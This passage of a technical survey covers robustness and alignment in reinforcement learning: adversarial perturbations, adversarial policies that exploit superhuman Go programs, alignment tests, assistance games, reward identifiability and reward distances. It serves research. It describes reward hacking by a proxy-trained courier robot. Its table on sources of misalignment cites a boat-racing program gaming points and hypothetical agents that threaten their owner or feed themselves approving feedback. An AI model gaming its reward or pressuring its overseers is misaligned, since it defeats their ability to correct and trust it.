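In the noisy version, the environment carries out a blend of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$, namely $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. This resembles a steady force, such as extra weight on a robot arm, and it makes sense only for actions that can be averaged. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent may now have to randomise. Suppose a car must swerve around an obstacle, steering anywhere from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and its reward is the distance it swerves in either direction. With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary can cancel any fixed choice by steering equally hard the other way, so the car earns 0. If the car instead chooses between full left and full right by a coin toss that the adversary can't see, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does.

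In simulated robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues found that training against these adversaries improved performance even without disturbances. Zhang and colleagues report the same for disturbed observations in several of their environments. No robust policy can beat the optimal policy in an undisturbed environment, so ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum in these tasks. The gain therefore reflects the limits of the training methods of the time, and doesn't show that agents can be made robust without losing performance in undisturbed environments.

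### Opponents in a shared environment

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack in which an opponent can affect an agent, called the victim, only by acting in the environment they share. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a car but can't edit the pixels in its camera. The actions of both the opponent and the victim determine the next state. The victim's policy is frozen, as it often is once a system is in use, so the opponent can treat the victim as part of the environment's dynamics. The opponent therefore faces an ordinary decision process and can train against the victim by ordinary reinforcement learning.

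Gleave and colleagues restrict themselves to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a partly cooperative activity such as driving, they note, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. In a zero-sum game, the standard measure of weakness is exploitability:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=v^{*}-\min_{\sigma}V^{\pi,\sigma}.$$

Here $V^{\pi,\sigma}$ is the agent's value when it plays $\pi$ against an opponent playing $\sigma$, and $v^{*}$ is the value of the game, the most that any policy can guarantee. The uncertainty set is the set of all opponents. Unlike plain worst-case value, exploitability is measured against a baseline, $v^{*}$, so an exploitability of zero means that no opponent can bring the agent's value below $v^{*}$.

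Nobody can compute this minimum for a game as large as Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states, so researchers train an adversary and measure how well it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that the result is a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the adversary was poorly trained.

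Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had trained for hundreds of millions of steps by self-play, meaning games against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker, with less than 3% as much training as the runner, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall over. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because a limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of the time.

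### Unchanged actions and unchanged value

Some definitions of robustness require a policy's value to stay nearly unchanged under a disturbance, while others require this of its actions, which is a form of invariance. Researchers often train policies for invariance, hoping that this will also preserve value. Zhang and colleagues, for example, penalize a policy during training whenever a permitted change in the observation changes its action probabilities.

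They justify the penalty with a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the largest change that a permitted disturbance can make to those probabilities, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Then the adversary can lower the policy's value by at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|\;\delta.$$

The bound is loose. When $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it multiplies $\delta$ by 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100 in discounted return. The bound is therefore informative only when $\delta$ is below about 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to penalize large $\delta$, but it will rarely give a useful guarantee for a trained policy.

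Invariance implies preserved value, but the converse fails, as Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, show for random noise. Let $T(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the agent observes $y$ when the true state is $x$. Noise turns the policy $\pi$ into a blurred policy,

$$\pi_T(u\mid x)=\sum_y T(y\mid x)\,\pi(u\mid y),$$

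where $u$ is an action. Their measure of robustness is the value lost through this blurring, $J(\pi)-J(\pi_T)$, where $J$ is the value averaged over starting states. They call it "robustness regret", although the baseline is the policy's own undisturbed value and not the best achievable one. A policy is maximally robust if the loss is zero or less.

Every constant policy, which ignores its input, meets this condition for any noise. A policy that a particular noise leaves unchanged meets it for that noise. But a policy can also meet it when noise changes its actions. For example, if two actions are equally good in every state, a policy may use one in half of the states and the other in the rest, and noise can change which of the two it takes without making the policy worse.

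Under this definition, a courier that always scans its parcel at the depot is therefore maximally robust. Freiesleben and Grote's general formula has the same gap. The definition even counts a policy as robust if it does the opposite of what each observation calls for, since noise would raise that policy's value.

Gleave and colleagues showed that making an agent invariant to its opponent's position can protect it from an adversary but weaken it against a normal opponent. They blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the opponent's reported position at a typical starting value. The sighted runner had lost 86% of its games against the adversary, and the blinded runner won 99%. But blinding the runner also raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

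Jarne Ornia and colleagues handle the conflict by ranking the two goals. Their lexicographic method first requires the policy's undisturbed value to be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best achievable, then looks for the most robust policy among those that qualify. If training reaches the global optimum, designers know they will give up at most $\epsilon$ of undisturbed value. If it reaches only a local optimum, the guarantee is relative to that optimum. The usual alternative adds a weighted robustness penalty to the reward, but designers can't tell from the weight how much performance they will give up.

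They tested the method on small grid worlds with a tolerance of about 1% of the reward. In a grid with moving obstacles, all three policies earned 0.91 without noise. With uniform noise in the observations, the ordinary policy earned 0.23, a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty earned 0.45, and the lexicographic policy earned 0.77. The comparison favours the lexicographic policy because it had trained for the same type of noise as in the test. A version trained for Gaussian noise earned 0.61 under uniform noise, still well above the ordinary policy.

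Another version penalised the loss of value directly and let the actions vary. It used a different learning algorithm and earned 0.56 in the noisy obstacle grid, against 0.43 for the version that penalised changes in actions. In two lava grids under the same noise, it did slightly worse than that version. The larger set of acceptable policies therefore helped in one task of three, and the results in that task varied widely between training runs.

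### Natural changes to the image

These definitions cover only disturbances within the chosen set. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested how much this limit matters for policies that play Atari games from screen images. Some policies had ordinary training, while others were trained with one of two adversarial methods, Zhang and colleagues' SA-DDQN and the later RADIAL, to withstand small changes to each pixel. Korkmaz changed the images in more ordinary ways, by adjusting brightness and contrast, rotating them by a degree or so, blurring them, or adding compression artifacts.

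When Korkmaz varied the strength of these changes, the adversarially trained policies often did worse than the ordinary ones. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 destroyed nearly all of the adversarially trained policies' performance but barely affected the ordinary policies. A policy can be "certified robust" under Zhang and colleagues' definition without being robust in general, because $B(s)$ in their Atari method contains only images in which every pixel is close to the original, and even a slight rotation can change some pixels completely.

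Korkmaz's broader claim, that ordinary training gives more robust policies, holds only for some changes. In a separate comparison on two games, with the strength of each change fixed, most changes ruined all the policies. One exception was blurring in the game BankHeist, which lowered the SA-DDQN policy's performance by 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary policy and for RADIAL.

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, so training against them protects a policy from fine-grained changes but makes it more vulnerable to broad ones such as changes in brightness. The blurring result fits this explanation, at least for SA-DDQN. The compression artifact results don't fit it well, because these artifacts also alter fine detail, yet adversarial training gave no clear advantage against them.

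### Superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversaries lost to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that it badly misevaluated. KataGo had this weakness even though Go seems a favourable case for robustness, since Go programs train against opponents from the start and play far better than any human.

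The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. They then blocked its trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which exploited an unrelated weakness involving stones that form a closed loop. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. With that much search, KataGo is far stronger than the best humans.

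*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already implemented the first by adding positions from the known attack to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which the adversary and victim took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness.

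Against the attack that prompted them, the two training defences worked. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% to zero against the program trained on added positions, and after nine rounds the other copy lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had met. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
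|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two rows without a defence come from Wang and colleagues' attack. Most of the new attacks were variations on the closed loop. Human players handle these variations easily, but the programs had to learn each one separately. At 512 positions per move, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never played it before.

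The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round program 81% of the time when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when it searched 4,096. To record such partial progress, Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness for a Go program: it should make no game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, an adversary should need a lot of computation to learn to beat it, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching further. By the second definition the defences were still weak, since training the adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

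Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, because a program trained this way meets only opponents that share its blind spots. Gleave (2022) found in earlier work on simpler games, reported in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that training against a population of opponents didn't prevent attacks but meant they required more resources.

*GARIP* (2026) examines another remedy, which penalises a policy during self-play for moving too far from a reference policy. The test again freezes the policy and trains a new opponent against it. In a two-player coin-collecting game, the new opponent averaged about −11 against either of two methods that update the reference during training, and +7.83 against one that keeps it fixed. But on a small board game, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25% of games against it. *GARIP*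 attributes this to the game, in which self-play doesn't cycle and the penalty only weakens play.

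## What does it mean for a policy to be aligned with an intended reward?

Nobody disputes what a Go program should do, which is win. The courier robot is different, because its training reward pays for "delivered" scans and its designers want delivered parcels. Epsilon-value alignment, as Brown and colleagues define it, judges a policy by the human's reward $R$. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ meets the definition under dynamics $P$ if

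$$\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{R,P}(s)-V^{\pi}_{R,P}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state }s,$$

and it is exactly aligned if this holds with $\epsilon=0$.

When $q$ is 0.95, the bridge earns 9.5 under the intended reward, the most the courier can earn, so a policy of always taking the bridge is exactly aligned. Taking the road has a regret of 1.5, so it is aligned to within 1.5. Scanning the parcel at the depot has a regret of 9.5. These regrets depend on the intended reward and the dynamics, but not on the proxy reward. If $q$ falls to 0.6, taking the road becomes exactly aligned and taking the bridge has a regret of 2.

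Taking the worst case over states makes no difference for the courier, which makes only one decision, but it makes the definition demanding in longer tasks. Suppose a robot delivers perfectly from the depot but would drive into the river if someone set it down on the far bank. Its regret from its usual starting point is zero, but it does not meet the definition, which also requires it to do well from states it would never reach by itself.

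### From policies to rewards

To predict what a robot will do in situations nobody has tested, it helps to know what it is optimising. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function $R'$ of its own. Let $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ be the set of all policies that are optimal under $R$. A rational robot is exactly aligned if

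$$\mathrm{OPT}(R')\subseteq\mathrm{OPT}(R),$$

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the human's. The rewards $R'$ that satisfy this condition make up the aligned reward set. They need not equal $R$. Ten times $R$ qualifies, and so does a reward that breaks a tie, for example by favouring one of two roads that the human considers equally good.

Alignment requires more than a robot's reward being consistent with good behaviour, in the sense that some policy the human considers optimal is also optimal for the robot. The all-zero reward is consistent in this sense because it makes every policy optimal, including taking the bridge, but a robot with this reward may equally well stay at the depot. A less extreme example is a reward that values the bridge and the road equally. It is consistent with taking the bridge, but a robot that optimises it may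 take the road.

### What a tester can verify

Brown and colleagues turn the aligned reward set into a test by assuming that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. For the courier, three features are enough: whether the parcel arrives, whether it is delayed, and whether the system registers a "delivered" scan. Their average values at $q=0.95$ are:

| Choice | Arrives | Delayed | Scanned |
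|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Road | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan at depot | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The intended reward gives these features the weights 10, −2 and 0, and the proxy reward gives them 0, −2 and 10. A robot with weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ strictly prefers the bridge to the road and to the depot if

$$-0.05\,w_1-w_2-0.05\,w_3>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\,w_1-0.05\,w_3>0.$$

The intended weights pass, giving 1.5 and 9.5, but the proxy weights give 1.5 and −0.5, so they fail the comparison with the depot. A longer task needs one such inequality for each pairing of an optimal action with a suboptimal one in each state, with discounted feature totals in place of single values. The tester works out the inequalities once from the human's reward and can then apply them to any number of robots without computing what each would do.

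A robot that passes the test is exactly aligned, but it can still be aligned if it fails. For example, suppose the human considers two roads equally good, and the robot ranks one first and the other last. The robot will always choose well, but it will fail the test because its ranking violates one of the inequalities.

Brown and colleagues prove that any of four kinds of query gives the tester enough information:

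- the robot's feature weights, which take a single query;
- its reward in individual states, which takes at most $k$ queries if there are $k$ features;
- its optimal values for states and actions, which take at most $k(d+1)$ queries if an action can lead to at most $d$ different states;
- its preferences between pairs of trajectories, where the number of random comparisons needed for a close approximation grows only logarithmically.

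All four results assume a rational robot that answers truthfully, shared linear features, and a human who can write down the intended reward.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in a finite environment, because a policy that chooses at random may happen to choose well every time. A courier that takes the bridge 99% of the time and otherwise scans at the depot would pass a hundred trials with probability 0.37. Its regret is only 0.095, so it is still aligned to within 0.1. If the tester knows the robot's action probabilities in every state of a finite environment, the tester can establish exact alignment by checking that every suboptimal action has probability zero.

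People can rarely write down their reward. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built alignment tests from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. When a program with a known reward stood in for the person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Each of these tests covers a single environment, but Brown and colleagues also show that two specially built environments can verify alignment across infinitely many. In both, the robot can either stay in its current state for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. The human's reward is rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If the current state is worth 0.6, the robot should stay in the first environment, where the gamble reaches the best state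 with probability 0.59, and gamble in the second, where the probability is 0.61. A robot that chooses correctly in both must value the state between 0.59 and 0.61 on its own rescaled reward.

If the answers are correct in every state, the two rewards therefore never differ by more than 0.01. A margin of $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ guarantees a regret of at most $\epsilon$, because each policy's value can then differ between the two rewards by at most $\epsilon/2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the margin of 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most 0.2 in every environment with the same states and reward, whatever its actions and dynamics.

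The result depends on strong assumptions. The tester must know the reward exactly, control the dynamics and see the robot's complete policy, and the robot must be rational in every environment. The margin must also suit the highest discount factor the guarantee is meant to cover. The all-zero reward is a problem here too, because a robot that is indifferent between all states could give the right answers by accident. The proof excludes this robot only because a constant reward cannot be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

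### What the word "aligned" applies to

Epsilon-value alignment is a property of a policy, and some recent work on language models uses the same idea. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies systems that generate several responses to a prompt and pick one using an imperfect reward model. It evaluates the result by its regret under the true reward for that prompt. Since the true reward is inaccessible in practice, the paper bounds the regret from above instead of measuring it. The bound depends on the reward model's average error, which is also defined in terms of the true reward.

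Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, apply the word to what the agent optimises. If $u$ is the human's utility for a whole history of events and $\tilde u$ is the agent's, both on a common scale, the agent's misalignment is the average gap $|u-\tilde u|$ over the histories that its own behaviour produces. They prove that

$$\text{value to the human}\;\ge\;\text{value by the agent's own utility}-\text{misalignment}.$$

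The two definitions give different results for an incompetent agent. A courier that optimises the intended reward but keeps getting lost has no misalignment in Everitt and Hutter's sense, but its policy has large regret. Both definitions can also miss a problem. Suppose a courier trained on the proxy reward hasn't yet discovered that it can scan parcels at the depot, so it takes the bridge. Its policy is exactly aligned. If we ignore the rescaling, its misalignment is also zero, because the two rewards are the same for everything it does. Only the aligned reward set reveals the problem, because the proxy reward is outside it.

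Everitt and Hutter also classify the sources of misalignment. They draw a causal diagram of the agent and its surroundings, and ask of each part whether its designers could have got it wrong and whether the agent could tamper with it. The answers depend on where the reward comes from:

| Source of the reward | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A function written in advance | The function is wrong, or the agent tampers with it, with the reward signal or with its own sensors | A boat-racing program circles to collect points and never finishes the race |
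| A person who gives rewards directly | The agent pressures, manipulates or misleads the person | A household robot threatens to break its owner's records unless it gets full reward |
| A model that keeps learning from a person | The agent corrupts the training data, or the model misreads them | A program that runs a city submits approving feedback to itself |

The boat-racing program is real and the other two examples are hypothetical. Replacing the written function with a person removes the risk of a badly written function, but the agent can influence that person. Everitt and Hutter have since replaced this report with a 2019 paper on reward tampering.

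Regret alone can't tell these sources apart, so the classification is useful for deciding what to repair.

### Alignment as a process

A third approach applies the word "aligned" to the interaction through which a robot learns what a person wants. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot should not simply adopt the reward it infers as its own. For example, if a robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should bring the owner coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

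"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines alignment as a game between a human and a robot. The reward $R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)$ depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human observes $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted reward, averaged over the possible values of $\theta$.

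In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A human acting as an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are clearly better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two kinds are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

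Expert demonstrations, which standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes, are therefore not always the best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, where the robot incurred less regret after learning from demonstrations chosen to be informative than from expert ones. The human was also simulated, so the result shows what people would gain by teaching this way, but not whether they actually teach this way.

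Solving such games is hard, but easier than solving general games with private information, because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Earlier work on these games, now usually called assistance games, used around ten or fewer possible rewards, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose own environment has about $10^{400}$.

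The optimal pair of policies assumes that the two players have coordinated in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". The difficulty is that the robot's inferences depend on the human's entire policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. For example, making one paperclip and one staple signals near-indifference only if a human with a clear preference would have made two of a kind.

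Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study whether a human and an assistant can learn to coordinate over $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the human has a preference $\theta_t$ and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. Their measure is assistance regret:

$$\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t).$$

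The first sum is the reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and the second is what the two players earned. For $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 0.63, they give efficient algorithms whose assistance regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve this for a larger $\alpha$, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. So in the worst case, efficient learning can guarantee only about 63% of what the best pair would earn.

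Assistance regret depends on both the human and the robot, so it can be high because the human signals badly. The game also includes no way to check whether the robot has learned the right reward, which Brown and colleagues' tests are meant to provide.

### Can behaviour reveal the intended reward?

All these definitions refer to an intended reward, and critics doubt that anyone can discover it. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. As Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, and rescaling a reward changes nothing that the person does. A third kind of ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward on every step:

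$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's value from that state shifts by the same amount, so no regret changes.

The remaining ambiguity depends on how the person chooses. At $q=0.95$, an optimal courier always takes the bridge, which shows only that the bridge is best. A courier who instead chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the option's value, takes the bridge about 4.5 times as often as the road, and this ratio shows that the difference in value is 1.5. If experts make mistakes in a similar, known way and rewards depend only on the state and action, potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026)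 credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and coauthors in 2021, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general states and actions.

Asking people to rank outcomes may not help. If a person ranks prompt delivery above late delivery, and late delivery above none, the values could be 10, 8 and 0, which makes the bridge best, or 10, 9.9 and 0, which makes the road best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons are insufficient in random environments for this reason, while comparisons with the right kind of random error reveal the sizes of the differences in value.

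Skalse and colleagues reply to the objection that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point. For most kinds of data, this condition holds as long as the robot works in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations.

It can fail when the dynamics change. If rewards may depend on the next state, two different rewards can produce the same behaviour at $q=0.95$. Suppose one gives 10 for a parcel that crosses the bridge and 0 for one that doesn't, while the other gives 9.5 in either case. Both average 9.5. When $q$ falls to 0.6, the bridge averages only 6 under the first reward, so a robot maximising that reward goes by road. The bridge still averages 9.5 under the second, so a robot maximising that one takes the bridge, with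 a regret of 2 under the first reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the expected reward learned in this way could take any value.

Demonstrations in several environments can remove this ambiguity. For example, seeing a person switch to the road at $q=0.6$ rules out the flat reward of 9.5. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward that transfers to new environments, even if they don't fully identify the reward.

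More environments don't help if the person's rationality is also unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A person who always takes the bridge may be maximising the intended reward, minimising the opposite reward, or taking the bridge whatever the reward. Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. A person who minimises $-R$ acts exactly like one who maximises $R$ in every environment, so further observation can't distinguish them.

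Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy. Degenerate explanations add almost nothing to that, while a realistic account of human biases adds a lot. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the complexity about the same. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language.

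Their answer is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or reasoning that observation alone can't justify. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and so must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming only that people don't systematically choose what they consider worst would rule out the reversed reward. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against learning values from behaviour alone, but a much weaker one against learning them from behaviour combined with a plausible model of human reasoning. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if behaviour doesn't follow the assumed model, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

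### Is there one intended reward?

A more basic objection is that there may be no intended reward to identify. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences, and that calling everything "reward" blurs the differences between preferences, goals, intentions and values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

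If a reward function is only approximate, the argument behind the two-environment test still limits regret as long as the error on each step is small. This should reassure someone who thinks a reward function can come close to what a person values, but it doesn't answer the view that no reward function can.

Changing preferences are easier to accommodate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let $\theta_t$ differ in every round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before the interaction starts. If preferences can depend on earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits on what the pair can learn. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what the person wants.

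These definitions mostly don't address differences between people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group with competing objectives as a possible extension, but their game has one human and one $\theta$. Brown and colleagues' definition can be applied to any reward function, including a group's, but the group has to agree on one first.

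## How wrong can a reward function be before optimising it misaligns the policy?

Even when everyone agrees on the intended reward, designers usually train the agent on an approximation of it. Some approximations are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by ten. But the courier's proxy reward is wrong only about the scan at the depot, and a courier that maximises it never delivers a parcel. To judge whether a proxy is good enough, designers need a measure of error that tracks regret.

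### Errors that change nothing

If the dynamics stay fixed, positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution of a reward function do not change how it ranks policies. Redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair the same.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and redistributing reward across next states without changing its expected value turns one into the other.

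Scaling and shaping preserve the optimal policies under any dynamics, but redistribution preserves them only under the dynamics used to compute the averages. A flat reward of 9.5 for taking the bridge therefore misleads the courier once $q$ falls to 0.6.

The ordinary distance between two rewards, treated as lists of values, can be a misleading measure of how similar their optimal policies are. For example, $R$ and $100R$ are far apart but have the same optimal policies, while the best policy under $0.001R$ is the worst under $-0.001R$, even though those two rewards are very close.

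### Distances that track regret

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping and scaling before it compares. The first step replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. If someone has added a shaping term to $R$, the expectation subtracts it again. The second step chooses a distribution over transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over it. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

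EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it can detect differences between rewards that would affect the optimal policy only under other dynamics. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. Both have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but if it sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, while someone who compared them by training a policy on each in the grid without slipping could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent.

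Their main theorem bounds regret. Let $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{R'}$ be optimal policies for $R$ and $R'$. Then

$$V^{\pi_R}_{R}-V^{\pi_{R'}}_{R}\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,R').$$

The constant $K$ limits how many times more likely a transition can be under either policy, at any time, than in the coverage distribution. The bound applies under any dynamics that meet this condition, but it is loose. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 400. If $K = 400$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lVert R\rVert_2 = 1$, the bound is 64,000 times the distance, although regret cannot exceed 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

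Skalse and colleagues object that $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the wrong yardstick, because it can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A guarantee that regret is below 5 is worthless if the worst policy is only 4 below the best. Their STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) also remove redistribution, which requires the dynamics. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and replaces the reward with

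$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]-V^{\pi}(s).$$

The advantage of an action $a$ under a policy $\pi$ is the amount gained by taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Dividing the list of advantages by its norm removes the scale, and the distance between two rewards is the distance between their normalised lists.

The courier can serve as an example, with a second proxy reward added. Suppose this one charges 2.5 for a bridge toll that the city has abolished. At $q=0.95$, the values and the distances from the intended reward are:

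| Reward | Bridge | Road | Scan at depot | Ordinary distance | STARC distance | Regret of the policy it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 9.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended reward × 100 | 950 | 800 | 0 | 1,230 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy that pays for scans | 9.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 1.78 | 9.5 |
| Proxy with the old toll | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 1.5 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric $d$ bounds regret from above. If $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$ under the proxy $R'$, then

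$$V^{\pi_1}_{R}-V^{\pi_2}_{R}\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{R}-\min_\pi V^{\pi}_{R}\big)\,d(R,R'),$$

where $U$ depends on the environment and the metric but not on the rewards. This covers every pair of policies, including poor ones. With the old toll, for instance, a courier could switch from always taking the bridge to taking the road seven times in eight and otherwise scanning at the depot. Both policies earn 7 under the proxy, but the switch costs 2.5 under the intended reward, more than the 1.5 lost by going all the way to the road.

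STARC distances also have a proven lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, so there is always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least that large. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both bounds must agree with it up to constant factors. EPIC has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have one for all dynamics, because every policy has zero regret in an environment where the agent's actions have no effect. Getting a tight measure from STARC requires knowing the dynamics, but designers who don't know them can still get a loose one from EPIC.

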